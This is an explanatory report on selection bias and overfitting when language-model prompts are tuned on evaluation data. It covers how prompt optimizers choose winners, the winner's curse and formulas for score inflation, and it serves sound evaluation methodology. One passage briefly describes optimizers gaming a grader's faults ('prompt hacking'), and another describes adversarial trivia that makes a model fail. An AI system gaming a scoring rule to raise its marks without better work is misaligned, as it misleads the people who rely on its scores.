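# Overfitting and selection bias when prompts are tuned on evaluation data

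## How prompts are tuned and where the reported score comes from

A benchmark for a large language model is a set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers put each item in a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and often run the model in a larger harness of prompts, tools, memory and control code. The score depends on the prompt and harness as well as the model, so a new prompt can raise or lower it without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers therefore try many versions and keep the one that scores best, and some use a program to automate the search.

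If researchers choose the best of several prompts and report its score on the same items they used to choose it, that score is on average too high. The prompt that scores highest in a noisy comparison usually does so partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new items. This is a form of selection bias, and the inflation of the winner's score is called the winner's curse. Overfitting is a broader term for fitting anything so closely to one sample that it does worse on the next.

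### Why the score moves, and why evaluators tune

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it builds its answer from those probabilities, token by token. The prompt is part of that text, so changing its wording changes the probabilities, even where a human reader would take the two wordings to mean the same thing. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns social scientists who label texts with such models that a small change of phrasing can shift the output slightly or substantially.

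Tuning a prompt can raise its score substantially. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions from HotpotQA, which ask for facts from more than one article. With the initial prompt, 19.3% of its answers matched the key exactly. After three optimizers each rewrote the prompt, the average on the same test questions rose to between 40.6% and 53.6%, depending on the optimizer. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, though they still asked for a bare answer in a fixed format. The reasoning probably explains the gain, but Han and Kim did not test its effect separately.

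Scores can fall just as far when a prompt changes. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used their optimizer to search for harmless-looking text that makes a model fail. Adding trivia about honey and the Nile to an otherwise complete prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score from 76% to 10% on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, with five runs per problem. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the prompt's answer format instead of a number.

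When scores swing that much, a score under one arbitrary prompt is weak evidence of what the model can do. An evaluator who had stopped at 19% would have badly underrated Haiku 4.5 on such questions. The legitimate reason for tuning is to find out how well a model can do when it is prompted well. Tuning by hand is slow, and the best practices change with the model and the task. In *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give these as the reasons to automate it.

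### The loop inside an automatic prompt optimizer

An automatic prompt optimizer is a program that proposes candidates, scores them on data and returns the best one. A candidate is one version of the prompt or pipeline, and the seed prompt is the version from which the search starts. Ramnath and colleagues reduce a large number of published optimizers to one loop:

1. Take one or more seed prompts, a set of items with known answers, and a metric.
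2. Propose new candidates, usually by asking a language model to rewrite the old ones.
3. Run the model on the items with each candidate and score the replies.
4. Keep the promising candidates, drop the rest, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.
5. Return the candidate with the highest score on those items.

In symbols, let $M(p,x)$ be the model's reply to item $x$ under candidate $p$, let $y$ be the right answer, and let $\mu$ be the metric, which gives each reply a mark between 0 and 1. The score of $p$ on a set of items $S$ is

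$$\hat A_S(p) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mu\big(M(p,x),\,y\big).$$

A developer would rather know $A(p)$, the average mark over all the items that the task could ever supply. Agrawal and colleagues define the goal of the search as maximizing $A$, while the survey defines it as maximizing the score on the validation set. Nobody can compute $A$, so in practice the loop returns the prompt $\hat p$ with the highest $\hat A_S$ and logs $\hat A_S(\hat p)$ as its final score. This report is about the difference between that score and $A(\hat p)$.

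Three optimizers come up again and again in this literature, and they fill in the steps differently.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting. At each step, OPRO shows a language model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, plus three sample items, and collects eight new instructions. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it scored every candidate instruction on the same 3.5% of the training problems, about 260 of them. Over the default 200 steps, it can score up to 1,600 candidates on those problems.

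MIPROv2 is part of DSPy, a software framework for building and tuning language-model pipelines. MIPROv2 runs training items through the pipeline and keeps the correct runs as worked examples. It then has a model write instructions based on those examples, the pipeline's code and a summary of the training data. It uses a statistical search to try combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of validation items, and selects the combination with the best score on the full validation set.

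GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of candidate prompts. It runs one of them on a few training items, and a language model reads the transcripts and feedback and rewrites part of the prompt. If the rewrite scores higher than its parent on those items, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set. GEPA also uses the validation scores to choose which candidates to rewrite next, favoring those that lead on many individual items. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

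### Training pool, selection set, held-out set

The training pool holds the items whose content may shape the proposals, as worked examples in MIPROv2 or in the transcripts that GEPA feeds to its rewriting model. The selection set holds the items whose scores decide which candidate wins. The held-out set holds items used for neither purpose, and the winner's score is a fair estimate of $A$ only on this set.

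The name of a data split doesn't reliably show how it was used, so a reader has to check which items were used to choose the winning prompt. Many papers call the selection set a "validation set" or "development set". But *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first version of MIPRO, made the final choice on the full training set of 500 items. It also had 500 development items and up to 2,000 test items. The training score in that paper is therefore comparable in kind to the validation score in a MIPROv2 log, because both are computed on the items used to choose the winner.

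The same items can also be used both to guide the optimizer and to score candidate prompts. In OPRO, the training problems supply both the sample items and the scores. Yang and colleagues left out a separate validation set by default because, in trial runs that had one, validation accuracy rose and fell along with training accuracy. They argue that if every candidate overfits by about the same amount, the best one on the training items is still a good one to keep. This reasonably supports using training scores to rank candidates, but not taking the winner's training score as an estimate of its accuracy on new items. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which follows prompt edits item by item, also used its validation items to give the optimizer feedback, so it does not call its validation gains independent. When the user supplies no validation set, DSPy's version of GEPA uses the training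 set for both feedback and scoring, and warns that this makes GEPA "overfit prompts to the provided trainset".

GEPA's own experiments separated the data more carefully. The optimizers had full access to the training items but could see only the scores on validation items, not their content. This keeps the wording of the validation items out of the prompt, but the validation score is still not a held-out score, because the optimizers used it to choose the winning prompt.

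Even a test set can end up being used to select prompts. For GSM8K, Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pairing of optimizer and model. They did not use the 1,319 test problems during the search, but they did use them to choose which instructions to list.

A small selection set provides little information, as *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) shows in a study of systems where several copies of a model argue over whether the evidence supports a claim. Two tuned versions each got 16 of the 24 development items right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points, or ten items, on 120 held-out items. With 24 items, one lucky answer adds more than four points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also used only 24 validation tasks for its search, but took its headline figure from 500 held-out tasks on 254 topics, none of which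 had appeared during optimization.

### Inflation and overstatement

Suppose a developer starts with a seed prompt that scores 62% on the selection set. A search tries a few dozen candidates and returns one that scores 71% on the same set. The developer then runs both prompts on a held-out set, where the seed prompt scores 63% and the selected prompt scores 66%.

| | Selection set | Held-out set | Difference |
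|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 62% | 63% | −1 point |
| Winner | 71% | 66% | 5 points (inflation) |
| Gain over the seed | 9 points | 3 points | 6 points (overstatement) |

Inflation is a candidate's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on held-out data, here 71 − 66 = 5 points. Overstatement of a gain is the improvement over the seed prompt on the selection set minus the improvement on held-out data, here 9 − 3 = 6 points. Inflation matters for judging how good the system is, and overstatement matters for judging whether the tuning was worth the money. The two differ by the change in the seed's score between the sets. Because the seed was not chosen for its score on the selection set, it may score higher on either set, and the difference is usually small if the sets are large.

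The proportions in this example are plausible. *SPLICE* (2026) describes an optimizer that evolves prompts by local edits, and reports validation and test scores for one arm of an experiment on SST-5, a task of grading the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. The seed prompt scored 54.0% on validation items and 56.2% on test items, and the winning prompt scored 59.9% and 56.3%. The winner's validation score was inflated by 3.6 points. Its gain over the seed was 5.9 points on validation items but 0.1 on test items, an overstatement of 5.8. These results come from one arm on one task, so they do not show how large the overstatement usually is. The study takes its headline results from test items to avoid such overstatement.

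### Why a frozen model does not help

This can happen even when nobody trains the model. None of the three optimizers changes the model's weights, which Agrawal and colleagues hold fixed by definition, but the search still fits the prompt's text to the items.

Part of the fitting is there to read. *TextReg* (2026) observes that prompts which overfit often grow longer and pile up narrow instructions for particular samples. A prompt that GEPA produced for HotpotQA began as a single line and ended as a page of advice. One piece of it covers the case where a summary gives the population of a small civil parish but the question is about the wider region, and suggests a search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. That looks very much like the trace of one training question, though it may well help with others. (*TextReg*'s main worry is a further one. A prompt can hold up on fresh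 items from the same source and still fail on related but harder tasks, and an ordinary held-out set will not reveal it.)

Outright copying seems rarer. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* searched 19 returned prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark and found none in 16, although this check would have missed paraphrases.

A prompt can depend on the selection set even if its text contains nothing about the items. Suppose a colleague writes 50 prompts without reading any of the items, and a developer runs all 50 on them and keeps the best. The choice of prompt still depends on those items, and a different draw might have led the developer to keep a different one. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* attributes its own shortfall on held-out tasks to this kind of selection, on a small sample with a noisy judge, and not to memorized answers.

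### The same thing by hand

Editing a prompt by hand, without an optimizer, can change its score substantially. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), Tom Silver gave GPT-4.1 ten planning tasks in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions and goals. He reworded the prompt until the model solved 80% of the tasks, then reworded it again until the model solved only 30%. He prints both prompts and asks the reader to guess which is which. The higher-scoring prompt asks the model to imagine that it is narrating a story, while the other tells it to reason step by step and then list the actions, with a short example of the format.

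Silver argues that a reviewer could not have detected his tuning. Papers commonly publish their final prompts so that readers can judge how much tuning went on, but his final prompt does not show this. He does not object to prompt engineering on a validation set. By "fiddling" he means changing the prompt to improve the score on a test set that should be held out. A careful researcher would not do this as brazenly as he did, but small changes over a long project have the same effect. Each time a researcher changes the prompt because of a test score, the test set becomes a little more of a selection set, and researchers, unlike optimizers, rarely log how many versions they tried.

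It is unclear how much of the 50-point gap is real, because ten tasks are very few. A prompt that truly solved 55% of such tasks would get eight or more out of ten right about one time in ten, and three or fewer about as often. Silver also reports no run of the two prompts on fresh tasks. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that hand-tuning can change a score without leaving a visible trace, but it doesn't show how much of such a gain would last.

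### Three things it is not

Contamination means that test items, often with their answers, were in the model's training data. A model trained on a benchmark's answers would score too high even with the seed prompt, before any tuning, whereas selection bias arises even with items written after the model's training. The precautions against the two problems partly overlap. Fang and colleagues tell researchers to keep the labelled texts for evaluation strictly out of both the training data and the examples in the prompt.

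Prompts that mean nearly the same thing can differ in their real accuracy, which is called sensitivity to wording. On the GSM8K test set, Yang and colleagues measured 71.8% for "Let's think step by step.", 60.5% for "Let's solve the problem together." and 49.4% for a sentence that combines the two. Gaps that wide on 1,319 problems are not sampling luck, and they should reappear on new problems of the same kind. The winner's curse, by contrast, concerns the part of a prompt's lead that would not reappear.

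Metric gaming happens when a prompt raises the score by exploiting a fault in the scoring rule, without improving the work. For example, if a grader accepts any reply that contains the right option, a prompt that makes the model list all the options would earn full marks. Han and Kim cite *PrefPO*, a 2026 study by Singhal and colleagues, which describes optimizers that game the evaluation criteria in this general way and calls it prompt hacking. Testing on new items does not reveal the problem, because the same faulty grader marks them too.

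## Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer writes a fixed list of $K$ prompts before looking at any items, scores each prompt once on the same $n$ items, and keeps the one with the highest score. Most real searches are more complicated because they add new prompts in response to earlier scores, but the bias already appears in this simple case, where we can calculate its size.

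If the items are a random sample from the task, the score of any prompt $p$ chosen in advance is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy $A(p)$. The score will be too high on some samples and too low on others, but the errors average out to zero over many samples. The highest of several scores is too high on average, because which prompt scores highest depends on the sample, and it is usually one whose error happens to be positive.

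Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In that setting, an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They credit Brown (1974) and Harrison and March (1984) with earlier, unnamed versions of the idea. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the analyst should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

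### Fifty equally good prompts

Now take 50 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a selection set of 200 items. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$e=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}}\approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points. Let $\kappa_K$ be the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean zero and standard deviation one. For 50 draws it is 2.25. If the prompts' errors are independent, the winner's expected score is therefore about

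$$70+2.25\times 3.2\approx 77\%.$$

Every prompt on the list has a true accuracy of 70%, so the one that appears to reach 77% will fall back to 70% on new items. A single 70% prompt has only about a 1 in 90 chance of getting 155 or more of the 200 items right, but with 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one prompt does so is above 40%.

### Why error shared by all the prompts cancels

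Independence is unrealistic here, because all the prompts go to the same model and face the same items. If the sample happens to contain many easy items, every score rises together. So it helps to split the error of prompt $k$ into a part $c$ that all the prompts share and a part $\eta_k$ of its own:

$$\hat A_k = A_k + c + \eta_k .$$

The shared part adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change which prompt wins. When all the prompts have the same true accuracy $A$, it simply moves outside the maximum:

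$$\max_k\,(A+c+\eta_k)=A+c+\max_k \eta_k .$$

Over many samples, $c$ averages zero, so only the individual errors contribute to the bias. If any two prompts' errors have correlation $\rho$, the individual part has standard deviation $e\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho=0.8$, that is 1.45 points instead of 3.2, and the winner's expected excess falls from about 7.3 points to 2.25 × 1.45, or about 3.3. Four independent prompts would produce about the same bias as these 50 correlated ones.

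A developer who keeps item-level results can estimate the individual part from how often two prompts disagree, meaning that one gets an item right and the other gets it wrong. For equally accurate prompts, the variance of the individual part is half the disagreement rate divided by the number of items. Two 70% prompts with a correlation of 0.8 disagree on about 8% of items, or about 17 out of 200. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 84.

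The shared error cancels when the developer compares prompts, but it remains in each score. Its standard deviation here is 2.9 points, twice that of the individual error. On roughly one sample in seven, the items are hard enough that even the best of the 50 prompts scores below 70%. The 3.3-point excess is an average over possible samples, and a developer with one sample can't tell how far off the winner's score is.

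Subtracting the seed prompt's score on the same items removes the error the prompts share but adds the seed's own individual error, which averages zero. So for a fixed list of prompts, the best score is on average inflated by the same amount as the gain over the seed is overstated.

### When one prompt really is better

The bias doesn't depend on the prompts being equally good. Let $p^*$ be the prompt with the highest true accuracy and $\hat p$ the one with the highest score. Then

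$$\mathbb E[\hat A(\hat p)]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[\hat A(p^*)]\;=\;A(p^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb E[A(\hat p)].$$

The first step holds because the winner scores at least as high as $p^*$ on every sample. The equality holds because $p^*$ doesn't depend on the sample, so its score is unbiased. The last step holds because no prompt on the list has higher true accuracy than $p^*$. So the winner's expected score is never below its expected true accuracy, however the errors are correlated or distributed.

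How large the bias is depends on how easily noise can change the winner. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with an error of standard deviation one in each estimate. Their original figures for the disappointment were too low because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, give these values:

| Distance between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
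|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.05 at a distance of 2, so a reader who relies on it will think the bias fades much sooner than it does.

With only two candidates, there is an exact formula for normally distributed errors of equal size. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between them and $\theta$ the standard deviation of the measured difference. The winner's score is then too high by an average of

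$$\theta\,\varphi(\delta/\theta),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. With 200 items and 8% disagreement, $\theta$ is about 2 points. Two equally good prompts give a bias of 0.8 points. If one is truly 2 points better, the bias is 0.5, and if it is 5 points better, the bias is only 0.04.

A large real difference between prompts therefore almost removes the upward bias in the winner's score. If one prompt would win on nearly every sample, its score is almost as trustworthy as if the developer had chosen it in advance. Correcting the score in that case could even make the estimate worse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared ways of estimating the effect of the winning version in a randomized experiment and found that the uncorrected estimate performed best when the real differences were large.

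Variation in prompt quality reduces the bias only if the best prompts differ in quality from each other. Adding 25 terrible prompts to 25 equally good ones makes the list much more varied, but luck still decides which of the good ones scores highest, so the bias hardly changes.

The winning score is too high on average even when the search finds the truly best prompt. Suppose that one of the 50 prompts has a true accuracy of 72%, the other 49 have 70%, and each score has the same error of 1.45 points as before. The search picks the better prompt about 22% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. But to be picked, the better prompt has to score higher than all 49 others, and it usually does so only on samples where it scores above its true accuracy. When it is picked, its score averages about 73.8%, which is 1.8 points too high.

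### How much of a winner's lead is real

These examples start from true accuracies that no developer knows. A more practical approach describes how much the candidates differ as a group. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) does this for programs in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Its formula covers a single round, comparing $K$ rewrites on items that no earlier decision has used. Each rewrite is measured by its gain over the incumbent, the instruction the program currently keeps.

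Let $\Delta_k$ be the true gain of rewrite $k$ and $\hat\Delta_k$ its measured gain. The model is

$$\Delta_k\sim N(\mu,s^2),\qquad \hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k,\qquad c\sim N(0,e_c^2),\quad \eta_k\sim N(0,e_\eta^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true gain, which is negative if most rewrites do harm, and $s$ is the spread of the true gains. The shared error $c$ arises because all the rewrites are scored on the same items and compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent scored above its true level on these items by chance, this error lowers every rewrite's measured gain. The individual error $\eta_k$ affects only rewrite $k$.

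Now compare each rewrite with the average of its round. The shared error drops out of this comparison, and two sources of variation remain, the real differences with variance $s^2$ and the individual noise with variance $e_\eta^2$. The expected share of a winner's measured lead that is real is the real part of that variance:

$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e_\eta^2}.$$

If the winner is 10 points ahead of the average and $h^2$ is 0.3, the best guess for its true lead is 3 points. Animal breeders use the same rule when they mate their best animals. The offspring inherit only part of the parents' advantage, because some of it came from good conditions rather than good genes.

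The winner's expected measured lead is $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}$. Multiplying it by the share that isn't real gives the expected overstatement:

$$\mathbb E[\hat\Delta_{\hat k}-\Delta_{\hat k}]=(1-h^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}=\frac{\kappa_K\,e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}} .$$

The factor $\kappa_K$ depends on the number of candidates, and the square root is the spread of their measured gains. When the prompts are equally good, $s=0$ and the formula reduces to $\kappa_K e_\eta$. As $s$ grows, the overstatement shrinks because more of the winner's lead comes from real quality.

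The following values come from the formula for 50 candidates, with the individual noise of the earlier example (70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8):

| Items | True spread $s$ | Measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 points | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 3 points | 7.5 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 6 points | 13.9 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 3 points | 13.4 | 3.4 | 9.9 |

The sets of prompts in the second and fourth rows are equally varied. The developer with 16 items sees a lead almost twice as large as the developer with 200 sees, but the real gain is only a little over half as large.

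The model holds only if the true gains are independent draws from one normal distribution. The errors must also be normal, have the same variance for every candidate, and be independent of the true gains and of each other. The items must be new to the search. If earlier rounds used them, the incumbent may have been chosen because it scored well on those items by luck, and the shared error no longer averages zero.

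The formula also describes the top-scoring rewrite whether or not the program accepts it. Programs that accept a rewrite only when it beats the incumbent add another round of selection, which can bias the result even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang give the example of one rewrite whose true effect is negative and equal in size to the standard deviation of the noise. If the rewrite is 3 points worse than the incumbent and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the rewrite beats the incumbent on about one sample in six. When it does, its measured gain is on average 4.6 points too high, so a loss of 3 points looks like a gain of 1.6.

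### The check on 600 held-out items

To test the model, Hu and Tang ran programs in which Alibaba's small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, usually producing four versions per round. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC) and bank customers' messages (Banking77), and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K). They also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items, which gave them a good estimate of its true effect. The nine settings differed in the task, the Qwen model and the software that ran it, and each had 55 to 152 rewrites.

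They then split the 600 items at random 200 times for each selection set size, which ranged from 8 to 256 items. In each split, they picked the winner of each round on the selection set and used the remaining items to measure how much of its lead over the round's average was real.

The observed share closely matched the predicted one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.034 on average when Hu and Tang used the actual distribution of effects, and by 0.064 when they used the normal formula for $h^2$. The formula overestimated the real share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because such rewrites increase $s$ but never come close to the top score.

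With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The formula explains this wide range. Hu and Tang's noise figures imply an individual error of roughly 3 to 8 points on 16 items. The true spread between the 7-billion-parameter model's rewrites was only 0.6 points on Banking77, so almost any lead had to be luck. On TREC the spread was about 7 points, similar to the noise, so a fair part of the lead could be real.

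The match is close partly because the predictions used a spread and noise that came from the same data, so it supports the form of the model more than its use as a forecast. In a harder test, Hu and Tang estimated the share using only the current and earlier rounds of the same run, and the average error rose to 0.10. The share applies to the winner's lead over the other rewrites in its round, not to its gain over the seed prompt. If every first rewrite of a poor seed is a large improvement, most of the gain over the seed can be real even when the choice among the rewrites is mostly luck.

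### Noise also makes the choice worse

The noise that inflates a developer's reported score can also lead the developer to choose a worse candidate. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied both effects in conventional machine learning, where researchers choose the hyperparameters (settings that training does not determine) that give the lowest error on a validation set.

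One experiment used an artificial problem whose true error rate could be computed. A classifier was trained with many combinations of two hyperparameters and scored on 100 random validation sets of 64 items each. Averaged over the 100 sets, the validation error closely followed the true error, so the measure was nearly unbiased. But on each single set, the validation error varied unevenly across the combinations, and its lowest value was far too optimistic. The models chosen this way ranged from much too simple to much too closely fitted to the training data. With 256 items per validation set, the choices came much closer to the best one.

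Cawley and Talbot conclude that a measure used to choose between candidates can be biased but must have low variance. An error that affects all candidates equally, like the shared error $c$ for prompts, leaves their order unchanged. Noise that affects each candidate separately can change the order.

More freedom to tune can make the result worse. On a dataset of heart patients, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one width setting for all 13 input features with a version that had a separate width for each. The second version can reproduce the first exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. It scored better than the first on the selection criterion (37.0 versus 42.6, where lower is better), but its error rate on test data was higher (22.8% versus 16.7%).

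They also measured the effect on reported results, using 13 standard datasets. They tuned two hyperparameters once on all the data and then estimated the error rate by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out one part of the data for testing. For comparison, they repeated the tuning inside each split, without the held-out part. The first method gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and on 11 of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. These biases are small next to those in the examples with 16 items, but many were about as large as the differences between competing algorithms that such studies are meant to measure.

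## How the bias grows with the number of prompts tried

Luck alone can produce a higher best score when a developer tries more prompts, and also when the developer scores them on fewer items. For a fixed list of $K$ equally good prompts scored on the same $n$ items, the winner's expected inflation is

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{v/n}.$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, and $v$ is the variance of a prompt's individual error on one item, which is half the rate at which two of the prompts disagree. The developer controls both $K$, the number of prompts tried, and $n$, but they have very different effects.

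### The expected maximum and its usual approximation

The exact value of $\kappa_K$ is an integral, which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives for any rank in a sample. For the largest of $K$ draws it is

$$\kappa_K=K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the distribution below $x$. Writers often use $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ instead, which is accurate only for very large $K$.

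| Candidates $K$ | Exact $\kappa_K$ | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |

Hu and Tang warn against the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ because their programs choose among only four rewrites per round. For normal errors, it is never below the true value, so it can serve as an upper bound. But a developer with ten prompts who used it to estimate the bias would subtract far too much.

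More accurate shortcuts exist. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives $(0.2069\ln\ln K+0.942)^4$ for $K$ from 2 to 100 million. This is within 0.005 of the exact value at $K=10$, 100 and 1,000. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) uses a version of an older formula, $\Phi^{-1}(1-\tfrac{1}{2K})$, which a spreadsheet can compute. It gives 1.64, 2.58 and 3.29 for the same three values of $K$, which is slightly too high.

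They also checked the shape of the curve on simulated data. They fitted increasing numbers of regression models to 100 data points, in a setting where no model could truly beat a simple baseline. The best model's apparent advantage rose quickly up to about ten models and slowly after that, closely matching the formula.

### Breadth is cheap, small item sets are not

The table below gives the expected inflation in percentage points for equally good candidates with $v=0.05$, which means two prompts disagree on 10% of the items. Hu and Tang's measurements imply values of $v$ from roughly 0.01 to 0.12, so 0.05 is realistic.

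| Candidates | 20 items | 100 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

For another value of $v$, multiply the entries by $\sqrt{v/0.05}$. If two prompts disagree on 40% of the items, for example, the inflation doubles.

With 100 evaluation items, increasing the number of candidate prompts from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles the inflation, from 3.4 to 7.2 points. Keeping 10 candidates but cutting the items from 100 to 20 increases the inflation slightly more. A developer with 100 candidates can halve the inflation by scoring them on four times as many items or by cutting the list to about six prompts.

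The number of items matters so much because the winning prompt's surplus of lucky answers grows more slowly than the item set. With 100 candidates, the winner gets about 5.6 more answers right than its true accuracy predicts on a 100-item set, and about 11.2 more on a 400-item set. Quadrupling the items therefore doubles the surplus but cuts its share of the items from about 5.6% to 2.8%. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) states this as a general law, in which the first quarter of the observations generates half of the total surplus.

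The entries for 20 items are probably too high, because the formula assumes normal errors and a score on a few right-or-wrong items has thinner tails. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared normal predictions with resampled scores from language-model configurations and conventional classifiers. The median ratio of actual to predicted bias was 0.60 with a budget of 16 items and 0.96 with 1,024. The normal predictions were worst when every candidate was more than 95% accurate. In that case, with eight separate items for each candidate, the predicted bias was nearly 8 points and the actual bias was 2.1 to 2.4.

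### When one team searches harder than another

A simulation by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, shows how trying more candidates for one system than for another can distort a comparison between them. They gave every candidate in both systems the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and scored them all on the same 500 items. They reported the best of 3 candidates for system B and the best of 3 to 50 for system A. Each row below averages 2,000 trials. The third column is the prediction from $\kappa_K$ and the individual noise of about 1.9 points implied by the simulation's set-up.

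| Candidates searched by A | Inflation of A's score | Predicted | A scores higher than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 1.6 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 94% |

Zhang and colleagues measured a lower bias than the one given by a curve based on $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. Most of the gap closes when the exact $\kappa_K$ replaces this approximation, although they attributed the gap to the curve being conservative for right-or-wrong scores on a finite set of items.

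The last column follows from the number of candidates each system has. When all the candidates are equally good, each is equally likely to score highest, so a system with 50 candidates beats one with 3 about 50 times out of 53. With 50,000 items instead of 500, A would still win about 94% of the time, though by a much smaller margin. A larger benchmark therefore doesn't make such a ranking fair unless readers also look at the size of the lead.

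Zhang and colleagues also simulated two teams that each drew their own items. The team with more candidates won 71% of the time when it tried 20 against the other team's 5, and 88% when it tried 100 against 5. If both teams had used the same items, it would have won about 80% and 95% of the time. Drawing items separately adds random variation that favors neither team, which hides part of the advantage of trying more candidates. Researchers give their own method the same advantage when they tune it over dozens of prompts and try only two or three for the baseline.

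### Two ways to allow for correlation

A developer can allow for the correlation between the prompts' scores in two ways. One is to keep the actual number of candidates but count only each prompt's individual noise, as the tables above do. The other is to keep the full standard error $e$ of a score and replace $K$ with the effective number of candidates, $K_{\text{eff}}$. This is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same selection bias as the real pool. If every pair of prompts has correlation $\rho$, the two methods agree when

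$$\kappa_{K_{\text{eff}}}=\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K .$$

For the previous section's 50 prompts with a correlation of 0.8, both methods give a bias of about 3.3 points. The first uses the individual noise of 1.45 points, and the second uses four effective candidates with the full standard error of 3.2 points. Combining the four effective candidates with the individual noise corrects for the correlation twice and gives 1.03 × 1.45, or 1.5 points, which is less than half the real bias.

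The effective number also depends on the size of the pool. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 2.4 for 10 prompts, 4.7 for 100 and 8.4 for 1,000, so an estimate from a small pool doesn't apply to a much larger search.

### Measurements on real prompt pools

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, measured the bias on real prompts. It used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and four correctness matrices, which are tables of which prompts got which items right. The matrices cover three text-classification tasks: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), Subj (whether a sentence is subjective or objective) and AG News (the topic of a news item). With such a matrix, a researcher can repeat the selection many times on random draws of prompts and items without running the model again.

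The preprint varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of items from 20 to 200. The bias grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, as the formula predicts. It reached 8.8 points on Subj with 100 prompts and 100 items, compared with 5.6 in the table above. Under the formula, a bias that large requires an individual variance of at least 0.12, so two prompts would have to disagree on about a quarter of the items. That is plausible for small models whose answers change easily with the prompt's wording.

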